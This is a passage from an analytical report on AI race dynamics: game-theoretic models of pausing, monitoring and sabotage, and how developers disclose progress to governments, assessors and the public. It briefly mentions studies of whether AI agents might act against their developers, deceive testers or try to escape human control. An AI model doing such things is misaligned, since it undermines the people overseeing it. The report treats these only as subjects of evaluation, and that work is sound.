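Here k is each state's performance and m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 95 per cent chance when it is 6. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is the case in which decisiveness is infinite.

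Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities improves welfare unless decisiveness is high. In an example from the 2022 draft, public knowledge makes disaster more likely only when decisiveness is above about 6. When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more, so states that know they are far apart gain little from cutting corners. They invest in safety, and only close rivals still take large risks. States that can't see the gap have to allow for a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race would be more decisive if progress came from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers were still searching for the right algorithm.

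Not knowing a rival's position can also lead to an unnecessary race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

These results support openness less strongly if rivals can attack. The states in the model choose only how much to invest in safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude preventive attacks. A state that learns it is far behind therefore does best by becoming more careful. If it could sabotage the leader, it might do that instead.

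### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* studies whether a firm can see its rival's conduct, specifically whether the rival has stopped advancing its technology. Two firms advance at the same steady speed, and neither can restart after stopping. A firm's position is therefore obvious from the date unless it has stopped. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that ends all profits, because in this model the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it.

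With the two firms level, a firm gains from continuing for another moment, even if its rival stands still, as long as

π′/π > λ

where π is the firm's profit, π′ is how fast its own progress raises that profit, and λ is the current rate at which disaster arrives. The stopping threshold is the first date at which this no longer holds. Suppose progress raises profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, while the risk of disaster starts at 10 per cent a year and doubles annually. The risk reaches 50 per cent after 2.3 years, so that is the threshold.

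Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the threshold. At that point, further progress is no longer worth the risk for a firm whose rival has stopped, so each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too. Continuing would be worse than stopping even if the rival stood still, and it can't be any better if the rival keeps going.

Even with perfect visibility, the firms continue longer than they should. Suppose each firm's progress also reduces the other's profit by 30 per cent a year. Advancing together then raises their profits by only 20 per cent a year, and they would do best to agree to stop after one year, when the risk reaches 20 per cent. Without an agreement, they continue for another 1.3 years because each firm ignores the loss it imposes on the other.

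A firm usually takes time to detect that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps advancing, which reduces the profits of the firm that stopped and prolongs the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh model the delay as random, with an average of 1/ω, so a higher ω means faster detection. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

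When news travels fast, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. The only benefit of holding out is the extra progress a firm can make before it learns its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions on profits and risk, the firms' expected overshoot beyond the threshold is at most of order 1/ω. Once detection is already fast, halving the average delay roughly halves the maximum expected overshoot.

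### When each firm doubts the other

So far, each firm has known that its rival is willing to stop if it sees the firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Trust is each firm's belief that its rival is willing to stop.

Their main numerical example starts after the stopping threshold, when both firms would be better off stopping together. If we read its time units as years, a continuing race leads to disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times the current year's profit to each firm, while racing forever is worth 1.18 times that profit. A firm that stops while the other never does gets 0.74 times that profit.

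Both firms can stop on a date they expect each other to keep, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm that thinks there is an 8 per cent chance its rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Stop on the expected date | Keep going until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Never stop |
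| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

If each firm takes three years to notice that the other has stopped, both can stop on the expected date, because waiting for confirmation would mean a long and dangerous period of continued development. With a one-year delay, waiting becomes more attractive than stopping, so each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped, and neither provides it. Stopping first doesn't work either, because the rival would still take too long to notice.

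A detection delay of four months is short enough to make stopping first worthwhile. At this level of trust, early stopping is possible when the delay is above about 2.3 years or below about seven months, but not in between. A modest improvement in monitoring that brings the delay into that middle range can therefore do more harm than good.

The amount of trust also matters. With a two-year delay, the example has three zones:

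- If each firm sees less than a 9 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once and another in which nobody stops.
- Above 17 per cent, stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise keep racing. Two willing firms may still hold out against each other, but the probability that they do so forever falls quickly as trust rises. If each sees an even chance that the other is willing, it is at most 4.4 per cent.

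These thresholds are low because racing in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping together is valuable. If disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, both firms would race forever unless each believed there was at least a 38 per cent chance that the other was willing to stop.

### Progress that stays hidden until release

In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published the same month, examines when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government making them. In its model, the firms can change speed at any time instead of stopping for good. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of it, so pacing means keeping level with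 safety research.

A firm's internal AI systems may be well ahead of those it has released. In one version of the model, capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a deployment lag. Each firm sees only how capable its rival used to be, so a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can race in secret until it releases a system more advanced than the agreed pace would allow.

The table shows solutions to their equations for an invented case. Safety research moves half as fast as full-speed development. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 per cent and reduces its rival's at a rate of 30 per cent. Firms discount future profits by 25 per cent a year.

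| Yearly risk of disaster when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest deployment lag at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10% | Pacing never lasts |
| 12% | 11 months |
| 15% | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 5.9 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

At low risk, each firm would rather race than slow down, however well it can see its rival. At high risk, the danger alone deters a firm from racing ahead, even if nobody can see it. Visibility matters at intermediate risk, where the fear of setting off a race keeps firms from cheating. If firms see each other's progress 11 months late, a cheat can gain the equivalent of five and a half months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, because both firms are now going as fast as they can. Even where slowing down together can last, there is another equilibrium in which both firms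 race.

Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest that an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by working inside a company.

Such disclosure would reveal much more than whether a firm was keeping to the slowdown. In this model, a firm infers how fast its rival has worked from how capable the rival's released technology is. A shorter lag therefore also gives a saboteur more current information about who is ahead. The firms in the model can't use that information to attack, since they choose only their speed. Fudenberg and Koh's literature review mentions proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotage, but their game doesn't include that threat.

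### A pause that becomes harder to enforce

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stopped while the follower carried on, the follower would take 12 months to catch up rather than six. This is because about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

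Both countries prefer a mutual pause, worth 2.5 to each, to a mutual race, worth 1. But each would most like to advance in secret while the other waits, which is worth 3.2. If monitoring exposes the secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and both return to a race worth 1.

The chance of exposing a cheat within w months is 1 − exp(−mw), where m is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of findings a month. To deter cheating, the countries need

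m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383 / w

With 12 months to respond, m must be at least 0.032. That minimum exposes only 32 per cent of cheats in time, but those caught lose enough to make cheating no better than cooperating.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which makes cheating harder to expose in time. A country that starts cheating later has more chips and can catch up sooner. In Gan's example, monitoring subtracts 27 times m from each country's payoff, and the last column shows how much of the 1.5 gained from cooperating is left after that.

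| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed | Gain left after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

After month 18.9, the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The pause could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but they would never agree to pause if it cost twice as much. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

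The gap between the two countries' capabilities stays the same throughout, so it is a poor guide to how much time each has to respond. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The countries would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start, and at the baseline cost they wouldn't agree to a pause.

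The countries in Gan's model can pause, advance in secret, or restart after a finding, but they can't sabotage each other. Gan also calculates how policies that slow the follower's research would help the leader. In the simplest version of the model, cutting the follower's own research by 10 per cent gives the leader about 0.6 months more to respond. Sabotage could have the same effect, so during a pause the leader may have a reason to attack the follower, just as the follower may have a reason to attack the leader.

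### Verifying a stop without revealing a lead

In principle, a project can prove that it has stopped without showing how far it got. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns from a signal that its rival has stopped, but not when. In practice, inspectors might confirm that a data centre was not training anything without testing the models it had already produced. This would give a rival the assurance it needed to stop too, without helping a saboteur work out which project was ahead.

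The timing of a stop can still reveal the leader. Suppose half of all projects are advanced, and projects pause when their own systems become dangerous. If 60 per cent of advanced projects and 20 per cent of the others have reached that point, news that a project has paused raises the chance that it is advanced from 50 to 75 per cent. Ding found the same problem with safety warnings. If all projects stop on a date agreed beforehand, the stop reveals nothing about who is ahead.

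An agreed stopping date therefore hides the leader best, but faster detection can undermine it, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Having one firm stop first avoids that problem but draws attention to that firm. If there are only two firms and each doubts the other, they may have to choose between an arrangement that protects the leader and one that still works when monitoring is good.

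Negotiators also need to know more than inspectors do about each rival's position in the race. In one equilibrium in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leading firm holds back while the other catches up, so both must know who is ahead and by how much. In Gan's model, the amount of monitoring depends on how quickly a cheating country could catch up, so the countries need a good estimate of each other's chips and research.

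Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up pursuing a dangerous technology. They compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. The leader keeps its promise because the laggard could otherwise start racing again. Stafford and Trager show that such a bargain can work without perfect monitoring, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. The two sides would have to reveal something about their positions to find out whether a bargain was possible, and the leader would reveal more each time it shared a discovery.

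Progress in algorithms is harder to monitor than data centres, and checking it reveals more about who is ahead. To catch a team that found a more efficient training method during a pause, inspectors would have to examine its research or test its latest models, and either would show how advanced the project was. A pause that covers only large training runs therefore protects a leader's secrets better than one that covers all progress, but it leaves more room for cheating.

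Monitoring can help an attacker even if it doesn't reveal who is ahead. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify compliance can threaten security. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is idle also learns where it is, how it gets its power and who can enter it. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause, which Gan discusses, would have each country declare its computing power and let inspectors audit its data centres. The declarations alone could help a saboteur list targets.

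Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, so the game leaves out the risk of sabotage. The table above gives an idea of how much that risk matters, though the calculation is not Gan's. At the start of the pause, the leader has a gain of 0.64 left after monitoring. If inspections exposed it to an expected loss from sabotage greater than that, it would refuse the agreement. After 12 months, an expected loss of 0.30 would be enough to end the agreement, and after 18 months 0.04 would be. More intensive inspections would probably also reveal more weaknesses, so the leader's expected loss might grow just as the loss it would accept shrank.

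Transparency about conduct can also protect a leader from preventive sabotage by making a rival less willing to attack. In the earlier strike example, the rival state attacks if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance of a threatening lead. If a confirmed pause lowered its estimate from 40 to 20 per cent, it would hold back without knowing any more about how advanced the project was.

It offers less protection from a rival that simply wants to win. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profit depends on how advanced the other firm's technology is, even after both have stopped, so if firms could damage each other's technology, attacking a stopped rival would still be profitable. With a four-month delay in the table above, stopping first is worth only 0.09 more than racing forever. A firm would therefore keep going if stopping exposed it to additional sabotage that cost it more than about a month's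 profit.

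## Telling some parties and not others: practice and proposals

A developer worried that secrecy will create suspicion and openness will attract attention can inform some people and not others. The leading American AI companies already share some findings with the US government and some internal data with outside assessors, while telling the public less.

AI companies' most important secret is how good their unreleased models are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains how this misleads outsiders. From released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times, and a single jump no longer fits the data. A rival that judged Anthropic by its released models would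 have underestimated both how far along it was and how fast it was improving.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest outside account of a leading company's progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It thinks AI's contribution to the research explains most of the increase.

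Anthropic showed METR data on training methods and computing power, the scores of internal models, forecasts for a future model and its own estimates of how much AI speeds up its staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

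Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could mean that competitors would copy Anthropic's work or that they would race to catch up, but copying seems the likelier worry. Anthropic let METR publish the news most likely to make competitors race, which is that Anthropic has doubled its pace. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its research down, which would have shown competitors where to invest. The same analysis would show a saboteur where an attack would do the most damage, so redactions made for commercial reasons may also protect against sabotage.

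A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He pointed out that a case against publishing the report does not apply to showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

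Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason isn't conclusive. A committee of legislators doesn't train AI models, so the report could accelerate a competitor only if it leaked. Anthropic may well think a leak is likely, but White doesn't make that argument in the letter.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR's work at Anthropic is becoming a standing arrangement. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares the six people involved to bank examiners who work inside the bank. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

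Anthropic gives two reasons for using assessors instead of publishing everything. Some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to match this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two months later, describes more limited access. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed. Mowshowitz (2026),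 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

The assessors can at least complain in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but because the dispute is public, they know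 not to read too much into a reassuring report.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

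The companies handled a more dangerous discovery differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they had used and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

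Withholding the methods makes the work harder for attackers to repeat. The joint announcement also omits dates, so neither company looks like the leader, though the statement doesn't give this as a reason. Omitting the dates offers no such protection against a foreign state, which learns that two American companies have reached this point.

Three days earlier, on 2 December, three federal bodies had announced that unnamed "American SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, called the same discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting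 warnings rattled markets. People who know that a danger exists but not how large it is have to guess, and some will overestimate it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compare their models

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of the company's progress that laboratories rarely share. During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

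loss = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores.

Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. He acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

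Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve "in kind". In Kocourek's patent race, a firm never answers a rival's disclosure with its own. Anthropic's reply shows that a company may behave differently when it hopes to agree on a limit, or at least wants to appear willing.

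Neither company revealed its whole position. Kaplan points out that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. He also thinks perplexity is easy to game, and expects a limit based on it to push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate how much perplexity misses. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov cautions that this may not apply to the leading companies' models. If it does, a rival who watches only perplexity will miss much of a leader's progress.

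### Whether any developer gives sabotage as its reason

Anthropic and OpenAI do not cite the risk of sabotage as a reason for secrecy in any of these statements. Anthropic cites malicious actors, commercial sensitivity and speeding up other developers, and Pachocki cites what competitors would learn. The joint statement comes closest, with its mention of tighter security and its remark that "American labs are not the only research labs". But tighter security also protects against theft, and the remark supports an appeal to replace vulnerable cryptography quickly.

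The companies may not expect sabotage, or may worry about it much less than about competitors. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a company doing that is reluctant to tell investors that a foreign state might wreck its data centres. Mentioning the risk would also suggest that the company thought its lead large enough to attack. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of whether they fear sabotage. So far, the idea that a leading company hides its progress to avoid sabotage rests on the models of contests and on arguments about states, not on anything these companies have said.

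### The case for telling the public

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secrecy, even from the public. If a company develops artificial general intelligence in secret, he argued, only a small group will be able to check whether the system is safe. That group will be busy and under pressure to stay ahead, and thousands of outside experts who might have caught a mistake won't know there is anything to examine. Secrecy would also leave the few people in charge with enormous power over everyone else.

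Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that other researchers can't test or improve on an assessor's verdict without seeing the evidence behind it. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an assessor's verdict is largely a judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The redactions in METR's assessment six weeks later are a good example of her concern.

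Legislators have also found the companies' answers inadequate. In August, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says that both companies replied but neither provided the information requested. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

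These arguments are strong where the danger is an accident or an abuse of power by the developer, because secrecy then excludes the people most likely to prevent it. They are weaker against the fear that a rival state will attack the leader. But much of what Kokotajlo and Cotra want made public concerns whether a system is safe, and a company could publish much of that without revealing how it trained the system or when it expects the next one. Safety information overlaps most with information about training and timing when the danger is the speed of progress itself, as in METR's assessment.

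### What the law requires

Under European and American law, developers mostly give sensitive information to officials instead of the public. The EU's AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission can learn of a large training run before it ends. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents. Officials must protect trade secrets, but the Commission publishes a list of the models it believes pose systemic risk. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it is unclear how much a developer must disclose about a model it only uses internally.

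California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state exempts these reports from its public records law. Developers must also publish their safety frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, much as METR did. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

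President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs and safety test results to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

None of these rules requires a developer to say how far ahead of its rivals it is, but an official who received reports from every developer could probably work it out.

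### How the proposals compare

The table sets out what each way of disclosing progress would reveal, assuming that a project has a lead it would like to protect.

| Proposal | Who learns what | What outsiders can infer | If it leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential report to government | Officials learn of the capability, and defenders learn what to repair | That someone has found a danger, once defenders start to act | Rivals learn of the capability and that the project hid it |
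| Independent assessors | Assessors see internal data, and the public reads their conclusions | Roughly how the project is doing, and that the redacted parts matter | Rivals may get detailed data on several companies at once |
| Delayed publication | Everyone learns where the project used to be | Where it probably is now | Rivals get current information |
| Threshold report without a score | Everyone learns that the project has passed a given level | Who passed it first, if reports come out immediately | Rivals learn how far past it the project is |
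| Simultaneous disclosure | Every rival learns every other rival's figure | The full standings | Little is left to leak, unless the public figures were combined |
| Securing the project first | Insiders at first, then everyone | Perhaps that the project has something to guard | Rivals learn of the lead before the defences are ready |

### Confidential reports to government

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (Joe O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) sets out such a system for AI abilities that can do serious harm as well as good. Developers and others who found evidence of such an ability would report it to a central coordinator, some because the law required it and others voluntarily. The coordinator would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies that could prepare a defence. Ding's model suggests that such a channel would bring in reports that advanced laboratories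 would otherwise withhold.

The December episode shows the limits of confidentiality. Millions of organisations have to replace vulnerable cryptography, and the government couldn't ask them to hurry without revealing that something was wrong. It withheld the companies' names for only three days. A flaw in a single product is much easier to repair quietly, since only its maker has to know.

A leak also becomes more likely as more people need to know. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients and 55 per cent with 40. A coordinator can reduce the damage by telling defenders what to fix but not who found it. But the coordinator would still have every developer's reports on file, and a spy who obtained them would learn what each developer could do and who was ahead.

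### Independent assessors

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become one of the few organisations able to compare them. That makes it useful for verifying a slowdown, but also a target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near misses. OpenAI has its assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI's premises, which should leave less to steal elsewhere.

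Redactions can themselves reveal information. Mowshowitz took METR's notice to mean that the full case for rapid acceleration was stronger than the published part. If companies redact most when they have most to hide, rivals will learn to treat heavy redaction as a sign of a lead. A company could avoid this by committing in advance to remove the same categories every time, whatever they contained. Its assessors would lose some good evidence in ordinary years, but rivals would learn nothing from the redactions.

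The subject of an assessment may also affect how much companies withhold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR said that, with a few exceptions noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The contrast with the later assessment of Anthropic's speed is consistent with companies being able to discuss safety fairly freely while guarding evidence about their progress, though two reports are too few to be sure.

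### Delayed publication

A delay protects a leader only if the standings change in the meantime. Suppose two projects compete and there is a fixed chance each month, r, that they swap places. The project that was ahead D months ago is still ahead with probability

[1 + (1 − 2r)^D] / 2

If r is 10 per cent, a three-month-old report correctly identifies the current leader 76 per cent of the time, and a year-old report does so 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. If r is 2 per cent, the year-old report is still right 81 per cent of the time. Delaying reports therefore works best in a close race where the leader changes often. It does little for a project with a long, steady lead, which is the kind rivals are most likely to fear.

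A delay can still be worthwhile if it lasts until the leader has finished or protected itself. The drawback is that defenders and critics also receive the evidence late.

### Reports that a project has crossed a threshold

OpenAI issued a threshold report in September, saying that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get the most powerful of these abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a report alerts defenders to prepare without revealing to rivals how far past the threshold the model is.

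The date of a progress report may reveal more than its content. If every project reports as soon as it crosses a threshold, the order of the reports shows which project is ahead. Reporting on fixed dates hides small leads. With quarterly reports, two projects that cross the threshold a month apart will report together two times in three, assuming that crossings are equally likely at any point in the quarter. A lead of three months or more will always show.

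Thresholds also tempt developers to stay just below them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. "Not yet 2" was defensible, but readers would have learned more from "about 2". How informative a threshold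 report is depends on the rule for handling cases near the line, and it helps if someone other than the developer applies that rule.

### Simultaneous disclosure

If every rival publishes the same figure on the same day, nobody has to go first, and nobody can read the others' results and then withhold their own. But this also reveals the full ranking, which drew sabotage onto the leader in Gürtler and Münster's game.

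An assessor could collect the companies' scores and publish only the average. With two companies, each could still work out the other's score. For example, a company that scored 50 and saw an average of 60 would know that the other scored 70. With four companies and the same average, it would know only that the other three scored 190 in total, not which of them was ahead. The Frontier Risk Report had four participants, which is enough for this to work.

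Pachocki's common limits allow a simpler approach, in which the assessor announces only whether every company is below the limit. Rivals would learn what they need to know to hold back together, but not how far below the limit any company was. If one company crossed the limit, the assessor would have to decide whether to name it, and naming it would identify the leader just when rivals had most reason to act against it.

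### Securing a project before revealing it

A leader could keep quiet only until an attack would probably fail. In the earlier strike example, a rival state weighed a loss of 100 against an attack costing 30. If attacks succeed with probability a, the rival attacks when

p · a · 100 > 30

where p is its belief that the lead is a threat. Once security has brought a below 30 per cent, attacking isn't worth the cost even for a rival that is certain. The leader could then reveal its position without drawing an attack, and nothing would depend on how well it kept the secret.

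Few projects could reach that point soon. The defences have to protect power supplies, chips and staff as well as files, and a measure that stops a thief from copying a model may not stop a saboteur from corrupting it. The example also treats the 30 as fixed, but a desperate state might pay more for a stronger attack. Until the defences are complete, the project still depends on secrecy, and a leak would give rivals a reason to strike quickly.
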